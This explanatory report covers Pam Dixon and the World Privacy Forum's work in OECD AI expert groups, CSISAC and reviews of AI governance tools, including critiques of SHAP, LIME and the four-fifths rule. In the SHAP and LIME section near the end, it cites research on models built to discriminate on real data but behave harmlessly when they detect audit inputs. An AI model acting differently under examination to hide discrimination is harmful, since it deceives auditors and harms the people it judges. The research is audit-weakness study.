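# The World Privacy Forum and Pam Dixon in OECD, UN and WHO work on AI governance

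## Who the World Privacy Forum is and how outside experts enter OECD work

The World Privacy Forum (WPF) is a small non-profit in the United States that researches privacy and data governance. Pam Dixon, a researcher and author, founded it in 2003 and still directs it. Since 2018 Dixon has taken part in expert work on artificial intelligence at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly wealthy member governments. Dixon has also held roles in a United Nations working group on statistics and in a network around the World Health Organization (WHO). WPF describes some of this work as helping to craft international texts. It is hard to establish how much an outside expert changed such a text, because many people work on it and much of the published information about Dixon's roles comes from Dixon and WPF.

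### The group and its work

WPF publishes research and advice for consumers, and Dixon testifies before the US Congress and federal agencies. WPF says in *About Us* that its money comes from the Rose Foundation's Consumer Privacy Rights Fund, the California Consumer Protection Foundation, individual donors, corporations and cy pres awards. Cy pres awards are sums from legal settlements that courts direct to a charity working in the field, usually because the money cannot practicably reach the people harmed. WPF does not name the corporations there, but it says it has policies to keep its work independent.

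WPF's finances are modest. Lucido Data's *World Privacy Forum* profile, based on the annual return that US charities file with the tax authority, shows revenue of about $505,000 and assets of $1.9 million for filing year 2024. It lists three officers, one of them paid. Siviq, which republishes the same kind of return, gives total expenses of $585,391 for a single year. WPF's staff page lists six people, including two consultants and a fellow.

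Dixon worked on consumer data before turning to AI. The U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 113-693*, lists Dixon as a witness at the Commerce Committee's 18 December 2013 hearing on data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people. In the written testimony, *What Information Do Data Brokers Have on Consumers?* (2013), Dixon discussed the scoring of consumers and asked for a legal requirement that brokers let people opt out.

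*The Scoring of America* (Dixon and Gellman, 2014), the longer treatment, followed on 2 April 2014. It described a trade in scores that rate individuals or households by how they are likely to behave, which companies calculate from thousands of details about people's pasts. The familiar example is the credit score, which US law has regulated since the 1970s, and people can find out about errors in it and dispute them. Dixon and Gellman argued that most other scores fell largely outside those laws. In the Los Angeles Times' *Data compilers’ secret scores have consumers pegged* (2014), Dixon's examples included a job security score that claimed to predict future income, a "churn score" for customers likely to leave their bank or phone company, and a health risk score that predicted a person's medical costs, which she called "a proxy score for how sick a person is".

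An objection came from the advertising trade. AdExchanger's *In Defense of Consumer Scores* accepted that card theft and covert tracking were real dangers but dismissed much of the alarm over privacy as "scare tactics". It disputed the harm, but by defending the scores it took for granted that companies use them. In *Scoring of America report in NYT, White House report*, WPF pointed to citations in the press and in a White House study of big data, and took credit for the term "consumer scores".

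WPF's 2014 summary describes the subject as "predictive consumer scoring". In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) called it a report on machine learning and dated the start of the work to 2007. The later label is partly hindsight, but a consumer score is a statistical model's prediction about a person, and the questions Dixon and Gellman raised about such scores (whether they are accurate, who can see them, how to contest them) come up again with newer AI systems.

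Kate Kaye, who co-wrote the 2023 report, joined WPF as deputy director in February of that year after more than two decades as a journalist covering technology and data. In *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Kaye called the 2014 study "an early precursor" of research that WPF still wanted to do.

### What the OECD is and what its Recommendations bind governments to

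Governments use the OECD to compare policies and agree on common standards. Its permanent staff, the Secretariat, does research, holds expert workshops and writes reports. Committees of government representatives direct that work in each field. Member governments adopt the OECD's legal instruments in the Council, which sits above the committees. The Digital Policy Committee, called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy in older documents, is responsible for AI. It proposed the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles, which the Council then adopted.

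A Recommendation is one of the OECD's five categories of instrument. Unlike a Decision, which is legally binding on every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted it, a Recommendation is "not legally binding". It is a political commitment, and the governments adhering to it are expected to do their best to carry it out. The AI Principles are a Recommendation, and White & Case's *AI Watch* notes that they create no enforcement powers or penalties. It counted 46 adhering governments as of July 2021, eight of them outside the OECD.

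Kaye and Dixon make the larger claim that OECD Recommendations "are also Customary International Law", open to adjudication under the auspices of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. Customary international law consists of rules that bind states because states follow them in practice, even without a treaty. In a note, they quote a similar definition from Cornell Law School, which covers obligations "arising from established international practices".

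The definition does not support the claim. It bases the obligation on what states do, and international lawyers generally add a second test, that states act this way because they believe the law requires it. Governments adopt a Recommendation on a particular day, and their own organisation defines it as non-binding, so adopting one is poor evidence that they believe they have a legal duty. A narrower claim could hold. If states widely followed a rule in the OECD's 1980 Privacy Guidelines and came to treat it as law, that rule might become custom. Showing this would require evidence for each rule, which Kaye and Dixon do not provide.

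OECD Recommendations often form the basis of national laws, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, which gives the Privacy Guidelines as an example. A person who helps to shape a Recommendation may therefore affect legislation in many countries, but only where governments choose to act on it.

### Four routes into the work

People take part in OECD work on AI in four capacities, and only government delegates have a say in approving a text.

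| Route | Who chooses the person | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Government delegate | A member government | Speak, comment on drafts, approve texts |
| Representative of a stakeholder body | The business, trade union, technical or civil-society body | Speak and comment on drafts |
| Invited expert | The OECD, for a particular task | Speak in the expert group and help to write what it produces |
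| Member of the expert network | Governments, stakeholder bodies or the Secretariat | Advise, mostly through groups on single subjects |

The OECD describes government delegates on AI as mainly the national officials responsible for AI policy in their own countries. The OECD's *AI, data governance, and privacy* (2024) examines how AI and privacy policy fit together. The Digital Policy Committee approved the report by written procedure on 20 June 2024, and the Secretariat prepared it for publication.

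Four stakeholder bodies have a recognised place beside the delegates: Business at OECD for companies, the Trade Union Advisory Committee for labour, the Internet Technical Advisory Committee for engineers, and the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) for civil society, from privacy groups to individual scholars. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group whose president sat on CSISAC's steering committee, traces CSISAC's mandate to the declaration from the OECD's 2008 ministerial meeting in Seoul (EPIC, 2017). The OECD formally recognised CSISAC that year. By 2017, CSISAC included more than 200 organisations, activists and scholars.

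CSISAC's members elect up to five people to the steering committee, who may then appoint others to balance regions, gender and expertise, up to a maximum of eight. In 2017, the council counted 66 ballots out of a possible 135. The notice that CSISAC (2021) published on 17 December lists Dixon as WPF's representative on a seven-person committee.

Between elections, CSISAC's representatives mostly attend committee and working-party meetings, send written comments on drafts and propose speakers for ministerial panels. After the June 2015 meetings, CSISAC claimed some success from this work, saying its volunteers had contributed to revised security guidelines whose principles included transparency, human rights and responsibility. This is CSISAC's own claim, and the guidelines had many other contributors.

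CSISAC and one of its members, EFF, describe the limits of stakeholders' role differently. In December 2015 CSISAC said that governments and stakeholders develop OECD recommendations together through a consensus process. EFF, which held an elected seat on CSISAC's steering committee, says more precisely that government representatives give the formal approval, by consensus among themselves. The OECD's account of how it adopted the AI Principles agrees with EFF's, so stakeholders may well influence the consensus but are not parties to it.

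At a ministerial meeting in Gran Canaria in 2022, the OECD's governments adopted a declaration on government access to personal data that companies hold. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Statement regarding OECD Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data*, Dixon addressed the ministers during the adoption meeting. Dixon asked for open processes that include civil society, while granting that some conversations need discretion. A civil-society representative could therefore speak directly to ministers, but civil society had probably been less involved in the drafting than it wanted, since Dixon would otherwise have had little reason to make this request.

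The OECD also brings in outside experts by setting up a group for one job and picking people for what they know. An invited expert may be present when drafting begins, earlier than someone who comments on a finished draft, but the group's text still goes to a committee of governments, which can rewrite it. Dixon had taken this route before AI was the subject. In June 2015 WPF announced, in *WPF Executive Director named to OECD health privacy advisory group* (2015), that Dixon would join a group advising on a draft Recommendation about the use of health data. A month earlier Robert Gellman, Dixon's co-author on the scoring study, was due to moderate a panel at an OECD workshop on the same subject, and CSISAC announced this as participation by one of its members. The routes therefore overlap, and a person may enter by one while belonging to another.

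The fourth route is the OECD.AI Network of Experts (ONE AI), an informal advisory network that the OECD launched in February 2020. Governments and the four stakeholder bodies nominate members, and the Secretariat adds others to fill gaps in expertise and balance the membership by region, gender and type of stakeholder. The OECD's *Pam Dixon* profile lists Dixon in three of the network's groups, on AI risk and accountability, AI incidents and AI futures. The OECD's *Kate Kaye* profile lists Kaye in the risk and accountability group. Both profiles carry the label "civil society".

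### Two bodies called AIGO

The OECD has used the abbreviation AIGO for two different bodies, which is the main source of confusion in accounts of this work. The first was an informal group of over 50 experts that scoped the AI Principles and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Its members came from government, industry, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. The second is the Working Party on AI Governance, which the Digital Policy Committee created in 2022. It is a standing body of government officials, with stakeholder representatives taking part, and it oversees the OECD's whole programme on AI policy.

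A claim to have been "in AIGO" is therefore ambiguous without a date. Civil society members of the 2018–19 expert group sat among experts working on a first text, while civil society participants in the Working Party on AI Governance represent a stakeholder body in an intergovernmental forum. In published accounts of WPF's work at the OECD, Kaye and Dixon use the name for the expert group, but Dixon's OECD profile uses it for the working party, where Dixon "co-chairs the civil society multistakeholder work". That phrase describes a role in organising CSISAC's contribution, which is separate from chairing the working party.

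### Official records and biographies

Dixon's many biographies do not always match the record. On its *About Us* page, WPF says governments ratified the AI Principles in 2018. The OECD Council adopted them on 22 May 2019, and ratification is a step for treaties. Lawfare's *Pam Dixon* page, a contributor's note on a US national-security law site, calls her "a delegate for OECD", which suggests that she acts on the organisation's behalf. The OECD itself labels her as civil society. This may only be loose wording, but it can make a member of a group look like an author of its text.

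An official membership list, committee document or election notice is better evidence of a role than a biography, because it comes from the body that granted the role, whereas a biography is its subject's own statement, even on an official website. Dixon's place on CSISAC's steering committee is supported by the stronger kind of evidence. The OECD profile contains both kinds. The OECD lists the expert groups and stakeholder label, but the paragraph beneath reads like WPF's own biography of Dixon, and a disclaimer says the opinions on the page are not necessarily the OECD's. The civil-society role on AI also appears in *Pam Dixon*, a 2022 OECD speaker note for an event, and in another that the OECD posted in 2023. The wording is so similar throughout that the descriptions probably share a source, so the repetition adds little evidence. A confirmed seat proves only that Dixon was there. Crediting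 Dixon with a change in a text requires more, such as a draft, written comment or colleague's account that ties the change to Dixon's proposal.

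## Writing the OECD AI Principles and the expert groups that followed

Civil society asked the OECD for a policy framework on AI before governments agreed to write one. Marc Rotenberg, then president of EPIC, spoke for CSISAC in the closing session of an OECD conference on AI in October 2017. CSISAC (2017) reported that it had urged the OECD to develop a framework similar to the Privacy Guidelines. In May 2018, the Digital Policy Committee agreed to form an expert group to scope principles for AI, aiming for a draft Recommendation in 2019. This sequence is weak evidence that CSISAC caused the decision, because the OECD had been working on AI since 2016 and, by CSISAC's own account, the conference chair also thought the OECD was the right place for such a framework.

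### From the experts' proposals to the Council's text

The expert group held the third of its four meetings at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 15–17 January 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group; WPF delegate*. The fourth was in Dubai on 7–9 February, according to the Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group Meeting*. The World Government Summit, which hosted the Dubai meeting, listed it as the group's last.

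Much of the experts' work was on definitions. They agreed on what an AI system is and described the stages of its life, from design and data collection to operation and retirement. The OECD (2019) published the results in *Scoping the OECD AI principles* on 15 November 2019, almost six months after the Council adopted the Principles. The paper states that the experts' work "informed" the draft Recommendation.

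The Digital Policy Committee developed that draft itself, according to the OECD's background note to the Recommendation. The committee drew on the experts' final document, consulted other OECD bodies and approved a text at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019, about five weeks after the Dubai meeting. The Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May. In June the leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies, welcomed AI principles drawn from it.

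The adopted text has five principles for everyone involved with AI. In their current form they ask for the following:

1. AI should contribute to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, for example by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
2. The organisations and people who develop, deploy or operate AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
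3. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it harms should get enough information to challenge its output.
4. Systems should be robust, secure and safe, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse.
5. Those responsible for a system should be accountable for it, which includes keeping its data and decisions traceable and managing its risks at every stage.

The OECD AI Principles also include five recommendations for governments, covering investment in research, the data and infrastructure that AI needs, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international co-operation.

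The right to challenge an output resembles what Dixon and Gellman wanted in 2014 for people with consumer scores. But many other privacy advocates wanted it too, and European data-protection law already gave people some protection against purely automated decisions, so the resemblance does not show that Dixon put the right in the OECD Principles.

The Council has changed the text twice. On 8 November 2023 it revised the definition of an AI system, which determines what the Principles apply to. The new definition allows for implicit as well as explicit objectives, and for systems that keep changing after deployment. It also adds "content" to the list of outputs, to make clear that the Principles cover generative AI.

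The revision of 3 May 2024 went further, adding references to misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability. It also called for ways to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm, and it expanded the passages on risk management and moved them under accountability. The Digital Policy Committee proposed these changes based on a five-year review it carried out through the Working Party on AI Governance. The 2018–19 expert group had finished its work long before, so its members cannot claim credit for the whole current text.

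### Who sat in the 2018–19 expert group

The OECD names 55 members in its list of participants. A recount by delegation gives these figures:

| Delegation | Members |
|---|---|
| National governments (23 countries) | 31 |
| European Commission | 2 |
| Business at OECD | 4 |
| CSISAC | 2 |
| Internet Technical Advisory Committee | 1 |
| Trade Union Advisory Committee | 2 |
| Invited experts | 13 |
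| Total | 55 |

Governments sent 31 of the members but did not necessarily employ them. At least six of these 31 worked at universities or research institutes, including both of Japan's members and New Zealand's only member. The OECD also thanks 17 contributors who were not members, bringing the total to 72 names.

CSISAC's two seats went to Rotenberg and Suso Baleato, its secretary. Dixon was one of the 13 invited experts, alongside Jack Clark of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind, and academics from Harvard and MIT. The OECD marks one other invited expert, Nicolas Miailhe of the AI Initiative, as coming from civil society. Counting Dixon and Miailhe, civil society had four of the 55 people in the group.

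The list also identifies the four people who moderated the subgroups on the definition of AI and on its lifecycle. One of them, Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute INRIA, was an invited expert like Dixon. Dixon's entry records only her membership, though she may still have contributed a good deal in discussion or in writing.

### "Delegate" and "crafted"

In notices from early 2019, WPF calls Dixon "a delegate of the AI Expert Group", but the OECD's term is "invited expert". The difference matters because a delegate normally speaks for whoever sent them. In *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (Dixon, 2019), WPF thanks the OECD for the invitation to "represent civil society" in the expert group. CSISAC had its own two members in the group to do that.

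WPF's account of its role in the committee that took over the draft is better supported. The World Privacy Forum's *Executive Director Pam Dixon to attend OECD Digital Policy Committee as delegate* (2024) describes Dixon as a delegate for civil society at the November 2024 meeting. Dixon thanks CSISAC and the Public Voice, a civil-society coalition, for making it possible to attend. The description fits the OECD's own use of "delegates" for the people whom stakeholder bodies send to its committees.

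Dixon's OECD profile places her in the expert group that "crafted" the AI Principles. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two invited experts in the group, described the group's role more carefully. According to the center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), the experts made proposals that the OECD reviewed and developed into the Principles. The World Privacy Forum once described the role almost as carefully. Its notice of 14 March 2019, *OECD Committee on Digital Economic Policy meeting, WPF delegate*, gives the group's task as preparing "an initial draft" and places the committee's review of that draft on 14–15 March, which matches the OECD's dates.

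On 18 November 2019 the World Privacy Forum published an announcement identical to its March one except for the dates. WPF wrote that Dixon was representing civil society as the committee "reviews the AIGO proposed guidelines" on 18–19 November. The Council had adopted the Principles six months earlier, so there was no proposal left to review. WPF most likely reused the old announcement for a new committee meeting, and the notice is not evidence of a second round of drafting.

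### Three expert groups and what they published

After 2019 Dixon became co-chair of CSISAC's work with the Working Party on AI Governance and joined three ONE AI groups. 

Under the OECD's (2024) terms of reference for the network, each group meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, and members serve unpaid for renewable one-year terms. CSISAC may appoint up to two members to a group, and anyone it adds after that is an observer, which makes little practical difference. The co-chairs try for full consensus but can accept "rough consensus", in which at least half the participants plus one agree.

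The group on AI risk and accountability is the one that includes both Dixon and Kaye. Its main product is the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which two OECD committees approved on 26 January 2026. Due diligence here means the process by which a company looks for harm that it might cause or be connected to, and deals with it. The OECD (2026) sets out six steps. A company should:

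1. write responsible conduct into its policies and management;
2. identify and assess harmful impacts;
3. stop, prevent or reduce them;
4. track the results;
5. communicate what it has done;
6. provide or co-operate in a remedy where appropriate.

The voluntary guidance applies to suppliers of data, computing power or finance, to companies that develop and deploy AI, and to those in any sector that use it. It therefore covers a bank that buys an AI system and an investor in the company that built it. The OECD bases the guidance on the work of an expert group with over 100 members and thanks CSISAC, OECD Watch, the unions and business for their comments. It does not name WPF or any individual contributors, so Dixon and Kaye do not appear.

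The group on AI incidents, which the OECD set up in January 2023, is better documented. Governments cannot easily learn from each other's AI failures if each collects different facts. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) therefore proposes a standard set of facts to report. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, such as injury, a breach of rights or damage to property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

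Perset and her co-authors, all OECD staff, started from four existing resources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, and an independent incident database. Together these contained 88 criteria. They kept a criterion if it appeared in at least three of the four resources or added an essential detail that the others missed. That left 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The first test is a simple count, which favours what the resources already record, and three of the four are the OECD's own. An expert's advice could probably have mattered most in the second test, because deciding which details are essential requires judgement.

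Perset and colleagues name Dixon twice in their acknowledgements. They thank her, with WPF as her organisation, as one of 44 people who made written and oral contributions, and they list her again as the contact for CSISAC's input. This is official evidence that she contributed to the substance and also acted for CSISAC. The acknowledgements do not show which of the 29 criteria, if any, she affected, and they do not name Kaye.

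The OECD (2023) lists Dixon among the participants at the first meeting of its expert group on AI futures, on 13 July 2023. The group then had 54 experts from at least 21 countries. Other participants included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the group's three co-chairs. The experts disagreed about how much attention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of task) deserved compared with harms already under way. They agreed to respect such differences rather than force a consensus.

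Over the next year the group used research, discussion and a survey of its members to identify 21 possible benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, as the OECD (2024) recorded after the fifth meeting. It then narrowed each list to ten, which the OECD published in *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024). The benefits include faster scientific progress, and the risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks and the concentration of power. The policy priorities include clearer rules on liability and "red lines" that AI must not cross. The lists reflect what these experts considered important, not how likely each outcome is, which the OECD planned to estimate in a separate forecasting exercise. The OECD's foresight work has continued with *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which describes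 four scenarios for how AI might advance or slow down.

The futures group met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The OECD records that some participants at the first meeting warned against making the OECD a "standard maker" and developing countries "standard takers". Dixon used the same terms in public sixteen months later. She may have been one of those participants, but the rule prevents anyone from checking, and the terms are common in debates about trade and regulation.

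Dixon's profile does not list her as a member of a separate ONE AI group on AI, data and privacy, a subject close to WPF's field. That group contributed to the 2024 report on how AI and privacy policy relate to each other. The OECD names Rotenberg, by then at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, as a member of the group's steering group.

### Membership and reorganisation since 2024

The OECD profiles that list Dixon's and Kaye's seats are undated, and the co-chairs review every seat at the end of each year. The OECD's website can also be out of date, and its *AI Risk & Accountability* page still describes the group as developing the due diligence guidance. The profiles are good evidence that Dixon and Kaye joined these groups, but weaker evidence that both were active in them in late 2026.

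The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which governments launched separately in 2020, has merged with the OECD's work on AI to form what the OECD calls an integrated partnership under the GPAI name. The merged partnership approved the incident framework in December 2024. Dixon attended the joint OECD–GPAI plenary that November as a delegate, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Recent and Upcoming WPF Events, Speeches, and Courses*.

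### Dixon's position at the Digital Trust Convention

Expert-group discussions are confidential, so Dixon's public statements are a better guide to what she argues for. On 15 November 2024 she spoke at the first Digital Trust Convention, a one-day event at the OECD's conference centre about online trust when AI can produce convincing fakes. WPF and the OECD were among the eight co-hosts. Sebastian Hallensleben, who also co-chaired the risk and accountability group, chaired the programme.

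One proposed response to fakes is to attach information about a file's origin to the file. In the World Privacy Forum's *Remarks of Pam Dixon at the First Digital Trust Convention* (2024), Dixon objected to including the maker's legal identity. Many countries require people to have a legal identity and limit how others may use it. Putting it into images and videos would give it a new use and create new chances for abuse. Dixon accepted that platforms may need to know who holds an account, but she preferred methods that look for suspicious behaviour, such as many accounts acting together. She also wanted each country to be free to choose solutions that suit its circumstances.

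The argument about abuse is strong where a government might punish people for what they publish. The alternative, analysing behaviour, can expose a co-ordinated campaign but is less useful against a fake video that one person posts once.

A second convention followed in Montreal in November 2025, and the organisers scheduled a third for 4 December 2026 in Paris, with WPF again as a co-host. The OECD's *The Digital Trust Convention* lists "privacy-protecting digital identities" among the topics for 2026. Digital identity therefore remained on the agenda, and Dixon would probably welcome the qualification "privacy-protecting", though many other people had also sought it.

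### Is this kind of participation worth it?

The reason to take part is that members can comment on reports before they are final. In June 2024 the co-chairs of the futures group invited members to comment on its draft report, and OECD staff planned to incorporate the comments before the Working Party on AI Governance reviewed it. Members with a good argument can still get a text changed with little effort at that stage, whereas a group that waits for publication can only criticise. Members can also suggest agenda items and speakers. For an organisation as small as WPF, that access is well worth a few hours a month.

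Much of the case against taking part comes from the same terms of reference. Members may not disclose the groups' discussions and papers without permission, so they cannot easily campaign on what they learn. The OECD expects them to act as "ambassadors" for the groups' work, which is awkward for an organisation that may need to criticise that work. It does not normally pay for travel, which favours members with money. Each member also has limited influence among 65 or 100 others. By mid-2024 several members of the futures group were asking for smaller subgroups because not everyone could contribute properly at meetings. The OECD can also say that it included civil society groups, whether or not their advice had any effect.

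The due diligence guidance is a useful test because civil society has published its own assessment of it. OECD Watch, a network of civil-society organisations that follows the OECD's standards for business, spent two years pressing for stronger text with other groups and unions. It welcomes that the guidance applies all six steps to AI, covers suppliers and users as well as developers, and emphasises consulting the people affected.

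Its disappointment is mainly that the guidance does not set out the wide range of harms AI can do to people, workers and the environment, and does not address governments as users, or misusers, of AI. The first omission is serious because a company can follow the six steps and still overlook a harm that nobody told it to look for.

OECD Watch also complains that the guidance only implies the weaknesses of other AI standards. This is partly unfair, because the OECD states in its summary that other frameworks deal less fully with stakeholder engagement and remedy. But the OECD does not call for those frameworks to be reorganised around its own approach, which OECD Watch wanted it to do.

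Civil society therefore seems to have had more success in shaping the process that companies should follow than in getting specific harms named. It may not be responsible for all of these gains, since the six steps come from general business guidance that the OECD had already issued in 2018. OECD Watch campaigned in public, CSISAC commented on the text, and Dixon and Kaye sat in the expert group. Neither the OECD nor OECD Watch has said which of these efforts produced which passage.

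## The review of the OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI

The OECD keeps an online catalogue of methods for putting its AI Principles into practice. In December 2023 WPF published *Risky Analysis*, in which Kaye and Dixon criticised some of the methods listed there. The catalogue and the criticism are both public, unlike the expert groups' discussions, so readers can compare what WPF asked for with what the catalogue now contains.

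### How the catalogue works

The catalogue grew out of a framework for comparing tools. A working group of the OECD's expert network developed the framework over ten online meetings, according to the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021). It is essentially a form to fill in for each tool, beginning with the tool's name, a link, a short description, and the name, type and location of the organisation that developed it. The OECD planned from the start to build a public database on this framework, and launched the catalogue in 2023.

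In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, "tool" covers almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy. Technical tools include software that tests for bias, procedural tools include guidelines and risk-management processes, and educational tools include staff training. The OECD lists metrics separately. Most are formulas for measuring a property of an AI system, such as its accuracy or fairness.

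Anyone may submit a tool, including people who had no part in making it. The OECD also uses software to find popular AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ChatGPT fills in some of the descriptive fields for these projects, and the data is then reviewed. Other organisations contribute in bulk. For example, a British database of technical standards supplies its AI entries, as Khullar describes in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*. CSISAC and the OECD's business and trade union bodies help with a biannual review, and the OECD says it removes entries that nobody has updated for two years.

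The OECD contradicts itself about how much it checks submissions to the catalogue. It tells contributors that it will vet a submission before publishing it, and says elsewhere that the Secretariat does this "to ensure accuracy and objectivity". But the footer of the catalogue's pages says the tools are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries", and the OECD's disclosures say it does not independently verify the accuracy, completeness or validity of what contributors write. It is likely that staff check that a submission is relevant and properly filled in and that nobody tests whether the tool works, in which case the OECD should not promise accuracy.

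Companies have a reason to blur the difference between a listing and an endorsement. Holistic AI, which sells software and bias audits, called several of its products "approved tools" when it announced that the OECD had accepted them. A customer could easily take that for a seal of quality.

The catalogue is still growing, though its listing shows no total. The OECD added entries on 5 and 6 November 2026, including software for running several AI agents at once. Some recent additions stretch even the OECD's broad definition. In June 2026 the OECD listed Amazon Nova Premier, with a note on the safety tests Amazon had run on it, although Nova Premier is a general-purpose AI model and so is itself something to be governed. The OECD also listed FlowMS, which looks for anomalies in the water use of Amazon's buildings and has little to do with trustworthy AI.

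### What Kaye and Dixon counted

Kaye and Dixon reviewed more than 30 items from governments and international bodies. They defined an AI governance tool as a guide, questionnaire, framework or piece of software for mapping, measuring or managing the risks of AI systems, and 18 of the items met that definition. Seven of the 18, or 38.9%, mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers have criticised. Two of the methods, SHAP and LIME, are used to explain an AI model's output. The third is a fairness test based on the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on hiring.

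| Publisher | Tool | How a disputed method appears |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's procurement directorate | Standard terms for buying AI | Mentions LIME as a possible way to explain a system |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Data science handbook | Covers Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, in a detailed workbook section |
| NITI Aayog, an Indian government body | Principles for responsible AI | Mentions SHAP and LIME |
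| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Veritas fairness method | Refers to the four-fifths rule and software based on it; a related document mentions SHAP and LIME |
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | AI Verify | Includes software that runs SHAP |
| US Government Accountability Office | AI accountability framework | Gives AI Fairness 360, a software package, as an example |
| OECD | The catalogue | Has 15 entries based on the disputed methods |

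The whole catalogue therefore counts as one of the seven. Kaye and Dixon attribute nine of its 15 disputed entries to SHAP, three to LIME and three to the four-fifths rule. They also give a figure of 12, which covers only SHAP and LIME. They repeat "at least 12" in their main findings, but the figure there should have been 15 because they are also discussing fairness measures.

### The four-fifths rule

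US federal agencies set out the four-fifths rule in 1978 guidelines on how employers select staff. Suppose an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.6. This is below four fifths, or 0.8, so the agencies would generally treat it as evidence that the selection process puts women at a disadvantage.

The guidelines leave room for judgement because a smaller gap can still be a problem and a larger one may not be, depending partly on the number of applicants. If ten men and ten women apply, hiring rates of 50% and 30% mean five men and three women, a difference that could easily be chance. If 10,000 of each apply, rates of 50% and 42% pass the test at 0.84, although 800 fewer women than men are hired and chance is not a plausible explanation. Kaye and Dixon report that in June 2023 the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity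 Commission called the rule "a check" and warned against relying on it alone.

Programmers have nevertheless built the 80% threshold into software. The three examples in the catalogue are Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing. The last two use a technique from a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues, who generalised the rule and proposed adjusting a dataset to remove the disparity. Someone can run this code on data about loans, school places or medical care in any country, possibly without knowing where the threshold came from. WPF calls this off-label use, the medical term for prescribing a drug for an unapproved purpose.

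The threshold can fail badly in a new setting. If a benefits office approves 98% of claims from one group and 94% from another, the ratio is 0.96, which passes easily, even though the office refuses the second group three times as often. The ratio of success rates is a reasonable measure in hiring, where employers reject most applicants, but with benefits people usually worry about refusals.

Software may also compare the wrong groups. Suppose an employer hires 60% of white women and Black men but 40% of white men and Black women, with equal numbers applying from each group. Hiring rates are then the same for both races and both sexes. A program that checks race and sex separately finds no disparity, even though Black women are hired at two thirds the rate of white women. Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering".

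### SHAP and LIME

Many AI models are too complicated for anyone to see directly why they produced a particular output. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input feature, such as a person's income, contributed to that output. Using them only requires feeding the model inputs and recording the results, so they work with any type of model. This has helped make them popular.

SHAP is named after the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 as a way to divide the gains from a cooperative game among the players. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the gain is the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction.

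A lender's model might predict a 60% chance of repayment for the average applicant. For one applicant, it predicts 75% using only income, 65% using only time in the current job, and 85% using both. Income adds 15 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17.5. Time in the job adds 5 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is 7.5. The two values add up to 25 points, the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average. With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so software usually has to estimate the values or take shortcuts.

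The values add up neatly, which can make them seem more precise than they are. The person running SHAP chooses which features to count as players. If the data include both monthly and annual income, the two may share the credit, and each will look less important than a single income feature would. The software also has to put in substitute values to find out what the model would predict without a feature, and this can create impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A value of 17.5 for income does not mean that a pay rise would improve the applicant's score by any particular amount.

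Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately say what SHAP values represented. Some trusted the tools because they were popular.

To explain a model's decision in one case, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case and records the model's prediction for each. As the OECD explains, it then fits a much simpler model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The simple model's weights are the explanation. Because LIME makes its copies at random, a second run can explain the same decision differently. Users can fix the random numbers to get the same explanation every time, but this only hides the instability. The simple model may also match the real one poorly, even close to the original case.

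LIME and SHAP both depend on artificial inputs, which a dishonest developer can exploit. In work that Kaye and Dixon cite, Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated when given real data but behaved harmlessly when they detected such inputs, so the explanations could hide the discrimination. Both methods can still help developers find mistakes in their own models, but they are weak evidence in an audit, where the company under examination may have something to hide.

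### How well the finding holds up

The seven tools show that these methods are common in official guidance, but not that governments misuse them. The review counts a passing mention of LIME in Chile's purchasing terms the same as working SHAP software in Singapore. It includes the Monetary Authority of Singapore's initiative, although the authority had warned that explanation techniques can themselves introduce bias. It lists the US Government Accountability Office only for naming AI Fairness 360, which also contains methods that do not depend on the four-fifths rule.

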